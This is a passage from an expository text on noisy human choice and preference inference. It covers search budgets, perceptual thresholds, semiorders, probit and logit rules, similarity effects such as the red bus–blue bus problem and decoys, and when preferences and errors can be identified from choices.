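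A computation budget that varies from one choice to the next can make choices look random even when the search itself involves no chance. Suppose a person always takes the better of two prizes when it is three steps away, but only 30% of the time when it is six steps away. They could do this by always looking at least three steps ahead, but looking six or more steps ahead only 30% of the time. A single logit rule fitted to equal numbers of both choices would predict that they take the better prize 65% of the time in each case. A learner trained only on the six-step choices would infer that the person prefers the worse prize.

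In the logit rule, the error rate depends only on the utility gap, and a large gap makes errors rare. But a person who stops searching early can miss an option that is better by any amount, if it is hard enough to find. They also tend to repeat the error. For example, someone who never looks more than three steps ahead will miss a prize six steps away every time. This may be why the position mattered more than the time players had in the chess games that Anderson and colleagues studied.

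### Evidence from mazes, chess and road crossings

Jacob and colleagues first tested their latent budget model on five simulated agents whose search matched the model's assumptions exactly. The agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in mazes with five exits of different values. The model predicted 44% of their moves and recovered their depths almost perfectly. A Boltzmann model, in which agents know where each route leads and choose by the logit rule, predicted 20%, no better than guessing among the four directions. Its precision estimates were also much the same for all five agents, so they did not show how far each one looked ahead.

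The gain was much smaller for human chess. The search starts from the moves people usually play in a position and explores the most promising continuations. The budget is the number of positions it examines. Without any search, the researchers correctly predicted 42.1% of 12,040 test moves. A fixed budget of 100 positions raised this to 43.6%, and budgets fitted to players of different strength raised it to 44.2%.

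The rival in this test, which reached 43.8%, fitted how closely the search sticks to the moves people usually play, rather than the amount of search. It is a different model from the Boltzmann model, and what it fitted resembles the pull of habit in the costly-thinking account. The latent budget model led by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points, or about 40 to 65 moves, depending on how the researchers grouped the games. Its budget estimates were at least plausible, since they were larger for stronger players and slower games.

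Chess tests only part of the method, because everyone is trying to win and the researchers estimated the value of positions separately from the budgets. In another test, a learner had to work out which of three colours a speaker was describing. The budget was the number of rounds of reasoning about how a listener would interpret the words. With games grouped by players' skill, fitted budgets gave an accuracy of 84.0%, against 83.9% for a fitted precision. When the researchers grouped the games by difficulty, budgets did worse than precision, at 82.7% against 83.5%.

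Later work on chess suggests that search mainly helps predict the moves of strong players. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, built a program that predicts how long a person would think about a position and searches in proportion. It matched 55.9% of human moves with search and 55.7% without, and search improved its predictions only for players rated about 2300 or higher, just below grandmaster level. Search made more difference when the program had to match its opponents' strength. Its rating differed from theirs by an average of 127 points without search, 80 with the same amount of search on every move, and 49 when the amount of search followed the predicted thinking time.

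Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, added a chess engine's analysis to an existing predictor of human moves. This reduced prediction error by 21.9% for players rated above 3000, but by only about 0.5% for those between 2500 and 2800. Error was measured by the negative log-likelihood, which is large when people play moves to which the predictor gave a low probability. Carlson compared versions with and without the engine's results on identical data, and attributes the gain for players above 3000 to the engine. The contrast with weaker players is less informative, because Carlson had engine analysis for all positions from players above 2800, but below that only for slower games, which were a small minority.

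In 2020, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues inferred people's goals by treating them as planners with a limited amount of computation at each step, and *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) builds on that work. The learner simulates how such a planner would pursue each candidate goal and compares the results with what the person did. The computation this takes is proportional to the number of candidate goals, the planner's budget and the number of steps, so assuming a small budget also reduces the computation needed for inference.

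In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) inferred both preferences and foresight from recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. The standard method assumes that people add up rewards over the whole future and follow the logit rule. Kim and colleagues kept a single set of rewards but combined several planners that looked different distances ahead, and they estimated which distances best explained behaviour in each situation. Their model predicted 64.7% of the pedestrians' actions, compared with 54.9% for the standard method, and 71.8% of the drivers' actions, compared with 62.9%. Part of the gain came from letting foresight vary from moment to moment, since accuracy fell to 61.7% and 67.5% when foresight was fixed within each episode.

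The method that predicted better inferred rewards fairly similar to the standard method's, with correlations of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. Repeated runs of the same method agreed only slightly better, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.88. The participants' actual rewards are unknown, so this agreement does not show that either method found them. A model that imitated people's actions without inferring rewards predicted best, at 68.9% and 79.4%.

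### Is this the best use of limited resources?

Bhui, Lai and Gershman (2021), in *Resource-rational decision making*, argue that choices that look random are the best people can do given the effort thinking takes. This approach, which they call resource-rational analysis, is appealing because one principle explains behaviour that researchers have often listed as separate biases. People choose inconsistently because removing the last few errors would take more effort than it is worth. They repeat familiar actions because habit takes little thought and is a useful guide when tomorrow is likely to resemble today. They may take a longer but simpler route across a city because they are less likely to get lost.

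People may not control how much they think. Ortega and Braun propose that people search until their resources run out, without reasoning about their limits. If so, they may put too much effort into trivial choices and too little into important ones. Ortega and Stocker's experiment cannot settle this because they hid the time limits, so participants could not plan around them.

The cost of thinking is also an assumption. Matějka and McKay acknowledge that their results depend on measuring it by entropy. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues prove in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2020) that, for given prior beliefs, other information costs can produce the choice probabilities of any random utility model with additive noise, including probit. A researcher who can pick the cost after seeing the choices can therefore describe very different patterns of error as optimal. Fudenberg and colleagues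 showed that the drift-diffusion model leaves researchers the same freedom.

The claim is easier to test if the researcher fixes the cost of information first and then changes the stakes. In Matějka and McKay's model, tripling every payoff has the same effect as cutting that cost to a third. If the payoffs triple, the driver with a precision of 1, who never took the coast road, should start checking the traffic and take that road on 80% of the days when it is better. A driver whose search has a fixed depth would keep missing it however high the stakes were.

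## What happens when two options are almost equally good?

People may choose inconsistently when two options are too close in value for them to tell which is better, even if they have plenty of time and the question is simple. The options need not be alike. For example, someone with £1,000 to spend might find a new sofa and a week in Rome almost equally good. Psychologists studied this limit in perception long before economists studied it in preferences, and they supplied much of the mathematics.

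### From perception to preferences

People cannot tell apart two weights, sounds or lights that differ only slightly. The nineteenth-century psychologist Gustav Fechner explained this with the just noticeable difference, which Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, describes as the smallest increase in a stimulus that a person recognises as an increase. In practice the limit is gradual. When people judge many times which of two lights is brighter, they are right about half the time if the lights are nearly equal, and more often as the difference grows. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues consider this one of the best-established facts in psychology. They note that a 1937 study found the same pattern for favourite colours, where choices could be checked only against each person's own ratings.

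Louis Leon Thurstone offered an explanation in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). Inspecting something, such as a specimen of handwriting, produces an internal response that Thurstone called the discriminal process. This response varies from one occasion to the next, and a person comparing two specimens prefers whichever produces the stronger response at the time. If the responses are independent and normally distributed with equal spreads, the choice probabilities follow the probit rule. The method works for qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting, so it could also measure preferences.

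Mosteller and Nogee applied it to money in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility* (1951), the gambling experiment that found S-shaped acceptance curves. Moscati reports in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* that ten Harvard undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard took part between February and May 1949. At each session they received a dollar to gamble with and saw a series of poker-dice hands, such as 66431. For each hand, they could decline the bet or roll five dice, winning a stated prize if they beat the hand and losing 5 cents if they did not. They knew the odds, and the prizes ranged from 2.5 cents to $5.07. The Harvard Crimson reported that half the offers were worse than a fair bet.

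To measure utility, Mosteller and Nogee needed to find the prize at which a person was indifferent between betting and declining. Indifference is hard to observe, so they borrowed Thurstone's approach and defined it as accepting the bet half the time. They gave declining a utility of 0 and losing 5 cents a utility of −1. If a person who wins with probability p is indifferent when the prize is x, then

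p × u(x) + (1 − p) × (−1) = 0, so u(x) = (1 − p)/p.

A roll of the dice had about a one in three chance of beating the hand 55221, so the prize that made a person indifferent between taking and refusing this bet had a utility of 2. Seven hands with different odds gave seven points on each person's utility curve.

Mosteller and Nogee then used the remaining choices to see how often people picked the option with the higher estimated utility. People did not always pick it, but they did so more often when the difference in utility was larger. The same pattern appears when people judge which of two lights is brighter or which of two weights is heavier.

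The utilities themselves are less well supported. Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955), in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, objected that the design did not test whether equal differences between the numbers meant equal differences in value. Almost every question also offered a choice between a gamble and not playing, so anyone who enjoyed gambling itself would seem to value the prizes more than they did.

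The point of indifference may also be misleading. The students generally needed better than fair odds to accept a bet half the time, and Mosteller and Nogee attributed this to utility rising more slowly than money. In *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, Khaw, Li and Woodford (2018) propose instead that people perceive sums of money imprecisely. When people judge which of two clouds has more dots, their accuracy depends on the ratio of the two numbers, and Khaw and colleagues assume much the same for money. Someone whose impressions are unreliable should not fully trust that a prize is as much larger than the stake as it seems. They will therefore sometimes turn down good bets even if they only want to make as much money as possible.

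Khaw and colleagues found in their own experiment that this model explained choices better than expected utility theory or prospect theory with added noise. If they are right, a learner that treats the 50% point as true indifference will mistake an error of perception for a dislike of risk. But their explanation does not fit everyone in the 1949 experiment, because the guardsmen tended to accept bets at worse than fair odds.

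### How much a small gap matters

Suppose the probit rule holds and the noise on each option has a standard deviation σ of 0.5. The noise in the difference then has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.5, or about 0.71. If one option is better by 0.1, the person picks it with probability Φ(0.1/0.71), or 56%. If it is better by 1, the probability is Φ(1/0.71), or 92%.

| Utility gap | Better option chosen | Repetitions to rule out an even split | Average loss per choice |
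|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 56% | about 300 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 76% | about 15 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 92% | about 6 | 0.08 |

The third column uses the usual 5% significance level. If a person chooses n times between two equally good options, the share of choices going to either one has a standard error of 0.5/√n. A learner can rule out an even split when the observed share is at least about two standard errors from one half. With 300 repetitions the standard error is 2.9 percentage points, so an observed share of 56% is just enough. If the person's true rate is 56%, the learner will still miss the preference about half the time, because the observed share is as likely to fall below 56% as above it. Detecting the preference 80% of the time would take about 620 repetitions.

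Few people would answer the same question 300 times, and doing so would rarely be worthwhile, because the wrong option is only 0.1 worse. The last column shows the average loss, which is this gap multiplied by the chance of an error. Errors are most frequent when the gap is tiny, but the average loss is greatest when the gap is about as large as σ. A learner that can ask only a few questions should therefore not use many of them on near ties. The exception is when the learner will use the answer many times. If an airline chooses the worse standard meal for a million passengers with the same tastes, the total loss is a million times 0.1.

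These figures assume that the learner knows σ, which repeated answers to a single question cannot reveal.

### Thresholds and chains of ties

Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, described the same limit without probabilities. In the simplest version, a person prefers x to y only if

u(x) > u(y) + δ,

where δ is the discrimination threshold. If neither option is better by more than δ, the person is indifferent. Luce's name for preferences of this kind is a semiorder.

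If options A, B and C have utilities of 5, 5.4 and 5.8 and a person's threshold is 0.5, the person cannot tell A from B or B from C, because each gap is 0.4, but prefers C to A, because that gap is 0.8. Indifference is therefore not transitive, whereas in textbook theory a person who is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, must also be indifferent between A and C.

Suzuki recounts Luce's example of someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. An experimenter prepares 401 cups, increasing the sugar from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. The person is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups but not between the first and the last. A learner that recorded every tie as an exact equality would infer that all 401 cups were equally good. An assistant that acted on this could swap each cup for the next, never making a change the person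 noticed, until they were drinking the five-cube coffee.

Preferences with a threshold still follow some rules. If a person prefers w to x and x to y, then w is better than y by more than two thresholds. No option z can lie within one threshold of both, so the person must prefer w to z or z to y. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved that, for a finite set of options, this condition and two others guarantee that some utility function with a fixed threshold fits the preferences. The other two are that nobody prefers an option to itself, and that someone who prefers w to x and y to z must prefer w to z or y to x.

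A learner can therefore check whether a threshold could explain someone's answers. Dohmen and Gerasimou tested whether answers fit a single ranking, which is a stricter requirement even if the ranking can contain ties. A person with a threshold can fail that test without making a careless choice.

### Forcing a choice or allowing a tie

The answers a learner allows affect what it can find out about a near tie. Benavoli and colleagues assume that a person who has to pick one option follows the probit rule. If the person may also answer "no preference", the model assumes they do so whenever the gap between the options is no larger than the threshold.

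With a threshold of 0.5, one answer of "no preference" shows that the gap is between −0.5 and 0.5. One forced choice reveals much less, because someone who picks A almost at random gives the same answer as someone who strongly prefers it. A near tie becomes apparent only when the choice is repeated, and when σ is 0.5, the learner needs about a dozen forced choices to estimate a small gap to within 0.5 either way with 95% confidence. Developers who make people pick the better of two chatbot answers, with no option to call it a tie, can't get this bound from a single comparison.

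Repeating the question adds nothing if the person has a fixed threshold, because they will say "no preference" every time, whereas 300 forced choices narrow the estimate to within about 0.1 either way. A learner that allows ties can learn more by adding a third option. In the example with utilities of 5, 5.4 and 5.8, the person prefers the best option to the worst but is indifferent between the best and the middle one. The best option is therefore more than 0.5 above the worst but no more than 0.5 above the middle one, so the middle one must be better than the worst, even though the person cannot tell those two apart.

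These inferences require knowing the threshold, which may vary between people and between kinds of option. "No preference" can also mean that a person does not want to think about the question, or that they find the options impossible to compare rather than equally good. In those cases, a learner that interprets the answer as a small difference in value will misjudge how much is at stake.

### How noise reveals the strength of a preference

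Perfectly consistent choices reveal only which option is better. When choices are noisy, a learner that knows the form of the noise can also work out how strong the preference is, as in the risotto example. In *A Mental Unit of Measurement*, Thurstone therefore proposed the spread of the noise as the natural unit for psychological measurement.

Economists call noise Fechnerian if the noise in the difference in value between two options has the same distribution for every pair. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that a learner can then rank options the person has never compared. Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee 60% of the time and tea over cocoa 80% of the time. Coffee must be closer to tea in value than cocoa is, so the person prefers coffee to cocoa. A learner that is also told the noise is normally distributed can subtract one difference in value from the other and predict that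 the person will choose coffee over cocoa 72% of the time.

This breaks down if some options are noisier than others. Thurstone gives a case in *Equally Often Noticed Differences* with three specimens of handwriting. The responses to B vary 1.5 times as much as the responses to A, and the responses to C vary 1.5 times as much as those to B. B is better than A by one standard deviation of A's noise, and C is better than B by one standard deviation of B's. The second gap is therefore 1.5 times the first, but in both comparisons people choose the better specimen with probability

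Φ( 1 / √(1 + 1.5²) ) = 71%.

A learner that assumed equal noise would conclude that the gaps were equal. If, as Khaw and colleagues suggest, people perceive larger sums of money more noisily than smaller ones, this mistake will be easy to make.

Noise also stops being informative when one option is so much better that the person never errs. *Threshold Luce Rules* (Horan, 2018) studies this by combining Luce's threshold model with the logit rule, which Luce proposed in a different form in 1959. The threshold model alone doesn't predict which of two indistinguishable options a person will pick, and the logit rule alone gives even a terrible option some chance of being chosen. In the combined model, a person first discards every option that is noticeably worse than another and then applies the logit rule to the rest.

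With a threshold of 0.5 and a precision of 1, a person choosing between options worth 5 and 5.4, or between 5.4 and 5.8, picks the better one about 60% of the time, at odds of 3 to 2. They always choose 5.8 over 5, which alone shows only that the gap exceeds the threshold. But the learner can estimate the gap by multiplying the odds along the chain from 5 to 5.4 to 5.8. This gives 3/2 × 3/2, or 9 to 4, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.8. If no chain of inconsistent choices connects two options, the learner cannot infer how much better one is than the other, even from unlimited choices.

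## Are options that resemble each other harder to choose between?

That depends on how they resemble each other. Options that are close in value, such as the sofa and the week in Rome, are hard to rank. But for a given gap in value, options that share features are easier to compare. Someone choosing between two flats in the same building, for example, can ignore the location. The logit and probit rules, in the forms described so far, depend only on the gap in value, so a learner that uses them can mistake an easy comparison for a strong preference.

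### Rectangles, lotteries and a pony

The psychologists Tversky and Russo showed this in 1969 with rectangles, because there is a known right answer to which of two rectangles is larger. *Moderate Utility*, by He and Natenzon, describes the experiment, in which prison inmates in Michigan were asked to pick the larger rectangle in each pair. Two of the rectangles had the same area but different shapes, and the inmates picked each of them half the time. A third was slightly larger than both. The inmates picked the third rectangle 85% of the time against the one of similar shape, but only 67% of the time against the other, although the difference in area was the same.

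He and Natenzon (2023), in *Random Choice and Differentiation*, fitted a model to 3,744 of these judgements. It splits the difference between two options into a part that affects value, v, and a part that does not, h. For rectangles, v reflects area and h mostly reflects shape. The chance of picking the better option rises with

v / √(v² + h²),

so a larger v always makes the choice easier and a larger h always makes it harder. This is why moving two options further apart can have either effect. Enlarging one rectangle helps people see which is bigger, while stretching it without changing its area confuses them. The estimate of h was 0.053 for rectangles of the same shape and 0.269 for rectangles of different shapes, about five times as much. (The paper's text names the same-shape pair as the harder one, but its own estimates and graphs show the reverse.)

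Choices about money follow the same pattern. Soltani, De Martino and Camerer gave 21 Caltech students a safer lottery and a riskier one, adjusted so that each student found them about equally good. They then introduced a third lottery. When it was plainly better than the safer one, students chose it 95% of the time over the safer lottery but only 78% of the time over the riskier one. When it was plainly worse than the safer one, students chose the safer lottery over it 96% of the time and the riskier lottery over it 67% of the time.

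A story attributed to the statistician L. J. Savage makes the same point. A child in a shop cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The owner brings out a second bicycle, identical except for a bell. The child immediately prefers it to the first bicycle, but still cannot choose between it and the pony. This is impossible under the logit rule. If the child picks the plain bicycle over the pony half the time, the two have equal utility. So if the child picks the bicycle with the bell over the plain one 99% of the time, the child must also pick it over the pony 99% of the time.

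### Dividing by distance

The moderate utility model, which Halff proposed in 1976, repairs this by dividing the gap in utility by a distance between the options:

P(A over B) = F( (u(A) − u(B)) / d(A, B) ).

F is an increasing function that equals one half when the utilities are equal, such as the cumulative normal distribution Φ. The distance d is zero only between an option and itself, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality, so going from A to C through B is never shorter than going directly.

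If F is the normal curve, the inmates' 85% corresponds to a ratio of 1.04 and their 67% to a ratio of 0.44. Since the gap in area was the same, the distance to the rectangle of different shape must have been about 2.4 times as great. A learner that assumed equal distances would infer that the gap was only 1/2.4 as large, which is inconsistent with people picking the two smaller rectangles equally often.

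Such distances arise naturally if the errors in judging two options are correlated. A child who is unsure how much fun cycling is will misjudge both bicycles by about the same amount, and the mistake cancels when the child compares them. It does not cancel in a comparison with the pony. If each option's noise has standard deviation σ and the correlation between them is r, the noise in the difference has standard deviation

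σ√(2(1 − r)).

If the noise in the two options' utilities is uncorrelated, the difference in noise has a standard deviation of √2 σ, as in the ordinary probit rule. With a σ of 0.5 and a utility gap of 0.5, a person then picks the better option 76% of the time. If the correlation is 0.9, they pick it 99% of the time.

### What the model rules out

A model with a separate distance for every pair of options still can't fit every pattern of choices. He and Natenzon work out exactly which patterns it can't fit, using three versions of the rule that preferences should be transitive. Suppose a person chooses A over B 60% of the time and B over C 80% of the time.

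| Condition | How often the person must choose A over C |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | More than 50% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | More than 60% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | More than 80% |

Suppose people choose A over B, and B over C, at least half the time. Strong transitivity requires the probability of choosing A over C to be at least as high as the larger of those two probabilities. Moderate transitivity requires it to be higher than the smaller one, unless all three probabilities are equal. Any choice rule that depends on each option only through its own utility, including plain logit and probit, implies strong transitivity.

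People's choices between the rectangles violate the strong condition. They picked the large rectangle over the one of similar shape 85% of the time, and the one of similar shape over the third 50% of the time. Under the strong condition, they would pick the large rectangle over the third at least 85% of the time. They did so 67% of the time, which satisfies only the moderate and weak conditions. Female túngara frogs choosing between the calls of three males show the same pattern. They preferred male B to A in 63% of trials, A to C in 84%, and B to C in only 69%. An earlier review that He and Natenzon cite found that choices frequently violate strong transitivity but usually satisfy the moderate and weak versions.

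He and Natenzon proved that, for a finite set of options, some utilities and distances fit a person's choice probabilities if and only if those probabilities are moderately transitive. To see why a fit implies moderate transitivity, suppose the person tends to choose A over B and B over C, and let r be the smaller of the two ratios of utility gap to distance. Then u(A) − u(C) is at least r × (d(A, B) + d(B, C)). By the triangle inequality, the sum in parentheses is at least d(A, C), so the ratio for A and C is also at least r. For the other direction, they construct suitable utilities and distances from any moderately transitive choices. If the distances did not have to obey the triangle inequality, the formula would fit any weakly transitive choices.

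This makes the model a compromise between flexibility and predictive power. If a person chooses A over B 95% of the time and B over C 95% of the time, weak transitivity allows them to choose A over C as little as 51% of the time, while moderate transitivity requires at least 95%. When the three pairs of options are ranked from most to least one-sided, weak transitivity allows all six possible orders, moderate transitivity four and strong transitivity two. With five options, moderate transitivity allows fewer than one in seventeen of the orders that weak transitivity allows.

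The model suits one person's repeated choices better than choices pooled across people. If a third of people rank three options A > B > C, another third B > C > A, and the rest C > A > B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. These group choices violate even weak transitivity, although each person's ranking is consistent.

A learner that assumes the model can still infer which option a person values more, because the person chooses that option more than half the time, but it cannot infer how much more unless it can work out from the options themselves how dissimilar they are. Otherwise, a 67% share could come from a small difference in value between two bicycles or a large one between a bicycle and a pony.

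### Measuring the difficulty of a trade-off

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, propose a measure of how easy two options are to compare. They add up the differences between the options on every attribute, weighting each by how much the attribute matters and ignoring which option it favours. Ease of comparison depends on the ratio of the overall gap in value to this total. The ratio is 1 when one option is at least as good on every attribute, and falls towards zero as advantages and disadvantages offset each other.

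Consider someone who uses 12 gigabytes of data a month and has to choose between phone plans:

| Plan | Monthly fee | Price per gigabyte | Total monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | $10.95 | $4.45 | $64.35 |
| Q | $11.00 | $3.45 | $52.40 |
| R | $32.00 | $1.60 | $51.20 |

Plan Q saves $12.00 on data compared with P but adds 5 cents to the fee. The gap in value is $11.95 and the distance is $12.05, a ratio of 0.99. Plan R saves $34.20 on data but adds $21.05 to the fee. The gap is slightly larger, at $13.15, but the distance is $55.25, so the ratio is only 0.24. People should therefore make more mistakes when choosing between P and R than between P and Q, even though more money is at stake.

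Shubatt and Yang tested this with 493 people, who chose phone plans for an imaginary customer and could earn more by picking the cheaper one. Each person made 50 choices, ten of which repeated earlier questions. When the ratio was close to 1, people changed their answer to a repeated question about 5% of the time. At the lowest ratios, they did so more than four times as often. In the best linear fit to the data, people pick the more expensive plan 6% of the time when the ratio is 0.99 and 26% of the time when it is 0.24. These results held after controlling for the size of the saving, so closeness in value cannot explain them.

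Shubatt and Yang found similar effects in other kinds of choice. Among 829 people choosing between payments at different dates, inconsistency again rose about fourfold from 5%. In existing data on more than a million choices between lotteries, it rose from 16% to nearly 30%. This evidence is less direct, because Shubatt and Yang had to estimate how much people valued the payments and lotteries before calculating the ratios.

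Correctly modeling where people make errors can matter as much as correctly modeling their preferences. For the lotteries, expected utility combined with trade-off noise explained 72% of the variation in choice rates. Cumulative prospect theory, which lets people misweight probabilities and treat losses differently from gains, explained 59% when combined with ordinary logit noise. The measure is limited because it treats all cases where one option is better in every respect as equally obvious, and treats the difficulty of a comparison as fixed, however much effort the person makes.

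### Red buses and blue buses

With three or more options, shared features cause a different problem for the logit rule. Suppose a traveller is equally happy to go to work by car or by red bus, and takes each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. The traveller should still drive half the time and split the other half between the two buses. But the logit rule gives equally good options equal shares, so it predicts that adding the blue bus will reduce driving from half the time to a third.

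This is the red bus–blue bus problem, and it also misleads a learner that infers preferences from choices. Suppose the traveller drives half the time and takes each bus a quarter of the time. The odds of the car against the red bus are 2 to 1, so under the logit rule βd = ln 2, or 0.69, and the learner infers that the traveller prefers driving. If the company ran ten buses in different colours and the traveller still drove half the time, the odds of the car against the red bus would be 10 to 1 and the apparent preference more than three times as strong. Using this estimate, the learner would predict that a traveller offered only the car and the red bus would drive 91% of the time instead of 50%.

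Grouping the options solves the problem when the groups are obvious. In the nested logit model, the analyst puts both buses in one group and allows their noise to be correlated, so they compete mainly with each other. But some options form no clear groups. For example, a person guiding a robot arm around a laptop can choose from a continuous range of paths, many of them nearly the same.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, designed a rule for this situation. They divide each option's usual logit weight by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is:

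P(option) ∝ exp(utility) / (total similarity to all the options, including itself).

Similarity is greatest for options with identical features and decreases smoothly as their features diverge. In the bus example, the car is similar only to itself, so its total is 1. Each bus is similar to itself and the other bus, so its total is 2. The weights are therefore 1, ½ and ½, which restores the car's share to one half.

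Bobu and colleagues tested the rule by asking people online to choose a route around an obstacle on a grid. One group saw one good route on each side, and 47.5% chose the left. Another group saw the same left route and three similar routes on the right. The logit rule predicted that the left share would fall to 23%, while LESS predicted no change. The observed share was 41%. With only 37 people in this group, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 57%, so the result counts against the logit rule but does not show that extra routes have no effect. People also favoured one of the three right-hand routes, which neither model predicted.

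The bus problem also affects robots that infer preferences from demonstrations. If a person demonstrates a path with many close neighbours, any preference that makes this path attractive makes its neighbours attractive too. The logit rule then gives the demonstrated path a low probability even under the correct preference, so the robot learns too little from it. The robot learns too much from a path with few neighbours, such as one that squeezes between two obstacles. In simulations with 1,200 sets of demonstrations for each rule, Bobu and colleagues found that LESS recovered preferences better than the logit rule when the simulated people followed LESS, but worse when they followed the logit rule. The benefit of LESS therefore depends on how people actually choose.

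They also had 12 people guide a real robot arm carrying a coffee mug. Nobody knew the participants' true preferences, so the researchers checked only whether the robot's estimates stayed consistent across different samples of alternative paths. When the robot learned from one demonstration at a time, LESS was generally more consistent than the logit rule in two of the three tasks. When it combined all 12 people's demonstrations, the logit rule was more consistent, possibly because a few paths with no close neighbours dominated its estimate in every sample.

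### When a worse option changes the choice

Adding an option can also make a similar one more popular. Huber, Payne and Puto reported in 1982 that people choose an option more often when the menu also contains a decoy that is clearly worse than that option but not clearly worse than its rival. No random utility model can produce this effect, because in these models an extra option can only take choices away from the others. LESS can't produce it either, because it predicts that an option will lose share when a similar one is added.

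Natenzon's Bayesian probit model (2019) explains decoy effects without assuming that a decoy changes what the person values. As Shubatt and Yang describe it, a person starts with the same beliefs about every option, receives a noisy signal of each one's value, and uses Bayes' rule to choose the option with the highest expected value. The errors in two options' signals are highly correlated when the options are easy to compare.

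Before looking, the child in the shop might expect every option to be worth 0, give or take 1. In the extreme case, the signals reveal only that the bicycle with the bell is worth exactly 0.2 more than the plain one. The child's best guess is then 0.1 for the bicycle with the bell, −0.1 for the plain one and still 0 for the pony, so the child always picks the bicycle with the bell. Without the plain bicycle, the child would have no reason to favour either remaining option and would toss a coin. The plain bicycle affects the choice because it provides evidence about the other bicycle, and this evidence matters less as the child learns more about the pony. This explanation fits a 2014 study by Huber and colleagues, in which decoys had weaker effects on people who knew the products well or already had clear preferences.

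Natenzon's Bayesian probit model assumes that people learn how much better one option is than another, and Shubatt and Yang object that this rules out some ordinary choices. A certain $5 and an 80% chance of $10 are both obviously better than nothing. In the model, a person who is never wrong about either comparison can never be wrong about which of the two is better. Shubatt and Yang assume instead that people get signals only about which option is better, so two options can both be easy to compare with a third and still be hard to compare with each other.

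This version predicts that the way a learner asks about preferences can reverse the answer. A 94% chance of $4.75 and a 19% chance of $23.50 are both worth about $4.47 on average. Suppose a person values each gamble by comparing it with a list of sure payments, from nothing up to its prize. The risky gamble is hard to compare with sure money, so an uncertain person tends to place it near the middle of its list, around $12, which is far too high. The safe gamble is easier to place because it is nearly the same as sure money, and the middle of its list is only about $2.40. The risky gamble therefore tends to get the higher value. If the person instead states what chance of winning $24 would be just as good as each gamble, the risky gamble is easy to compare and the safe one is hard, so the preference can reverse.

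In an experiment with 151 people, most preferred the safer gambles when they chose directly. When they instead stated the sum of money that each gamble was worth to them, the median for the risky gamble in one example was $1.50 higher than for the safe one. When they stated the chance of winning $24 that would be worth as much as each gamble, the median for the safe gamble was 28 percentage points higher. A similar experiment with 152 people and delayed payments produced the same reversal. A learner given only the prices would wrongly infer that most people would choose the risky gamble.

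## Can choices alone reveal both what people want and how they err?

Choices can reveal both what people want and how they err only when combined with further assumptions. Economists call a quantity "identified" if unlimited data of a given kind would leave only one possible value for it. Preferences can be unidentified even when the learner knows the general form of a person's errors, because a weak preference and carelessness can produce the same choices, as can a habit and a preference.

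### Weak preference or low precision?

Under the logit rule, choice probabilities depend only on the product of precision and utility. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) shows that multiplying the utility weights and the noise by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. So researchers usually fix the size of the noise by convention and measure utility in units of it.

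Adding a charge to one option can separate the difference in value, d, from the precision of the person's choices, β. For the person who picks A over B seven times in ten, βd is 0.85. If the learner adds a £2 charge to A and the person now picks each option half the time, A must be worth £2 more than B, and the precision is about 0.42 per pound. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (2026) describes the corresponding way to estimate a logit model. The researcher fixes the weight on cost at −1, so that the other weights are sums of money, and estimates the precision from the data.

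Researchers can safely fix the noise level by convention only while the scale of utility is free. If they have already set the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1, the noise has a definite size, and a wrong guess distorts the utility estimates. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) reports simulations in which joint estimates of utility and noise approached the true values as the number of questions grew. When the noise was fixed at a wrong value, adding questions barely reduced the errors.

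### Preference or habit?

A charge does not help with habit. Recall the driver with a 20% habit, who takes the coast road only 40% of the time when it is better by 1 and the precision is 1. The log-odds are

ln(0.2/0.8) + 1 = −1.39 + 1 = −0.39,

and a learner that ignores habit attributes all of this to utility, which fits the choices perfectly but ranks the roads backwards. If it then pays the driver to use the coast road, the two roads become equally likely at a payment worth 0.39, which seems to confirm that the coast road is worse by exactly that much. Lopsided noise can cause the same mistake.

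The learner can separate the driver's preference from habit by varying the driver's precision as well as the payment. Suppose that extra time raises the precision from 1 to 3. The learner can't observe this directly, but it can infer it from the log-odds, which rise by 1 per unit of payment when time is short and by 3 when it is not. Without any payment, the log-odds rise from 1 − 1.39 = −0.39 to 3 − 1.39 = 1.61. Since raising the precision by 2 raises these log-odds by 2, the coast road must be better by 1, and the remaining −1.39 is habit.

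*Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) proves that people's choices identify both their tastes and their cost of information if one observed factor shifts payoffs, another shifts the cost, and neither is related to people's unobserved tastes.

The calculation for the driver also assumed that the habit stayed the same. In the rational inattention model, habits depend on what people expect, so new payments or time limits can change them. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (Kristensen and Zhu, 2026) shows that, with enough variation, researchers can still identify how observed factors affect payoffs and information costs, even if people's beliefs are unknown and possibly wrong. Beliefs are harder to recover. If people also differ in ways researchers cannot see, researchers have to assume that people's beliefs are not too far from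 the truth. Either way, researchers can learn very little from options that people never choose.

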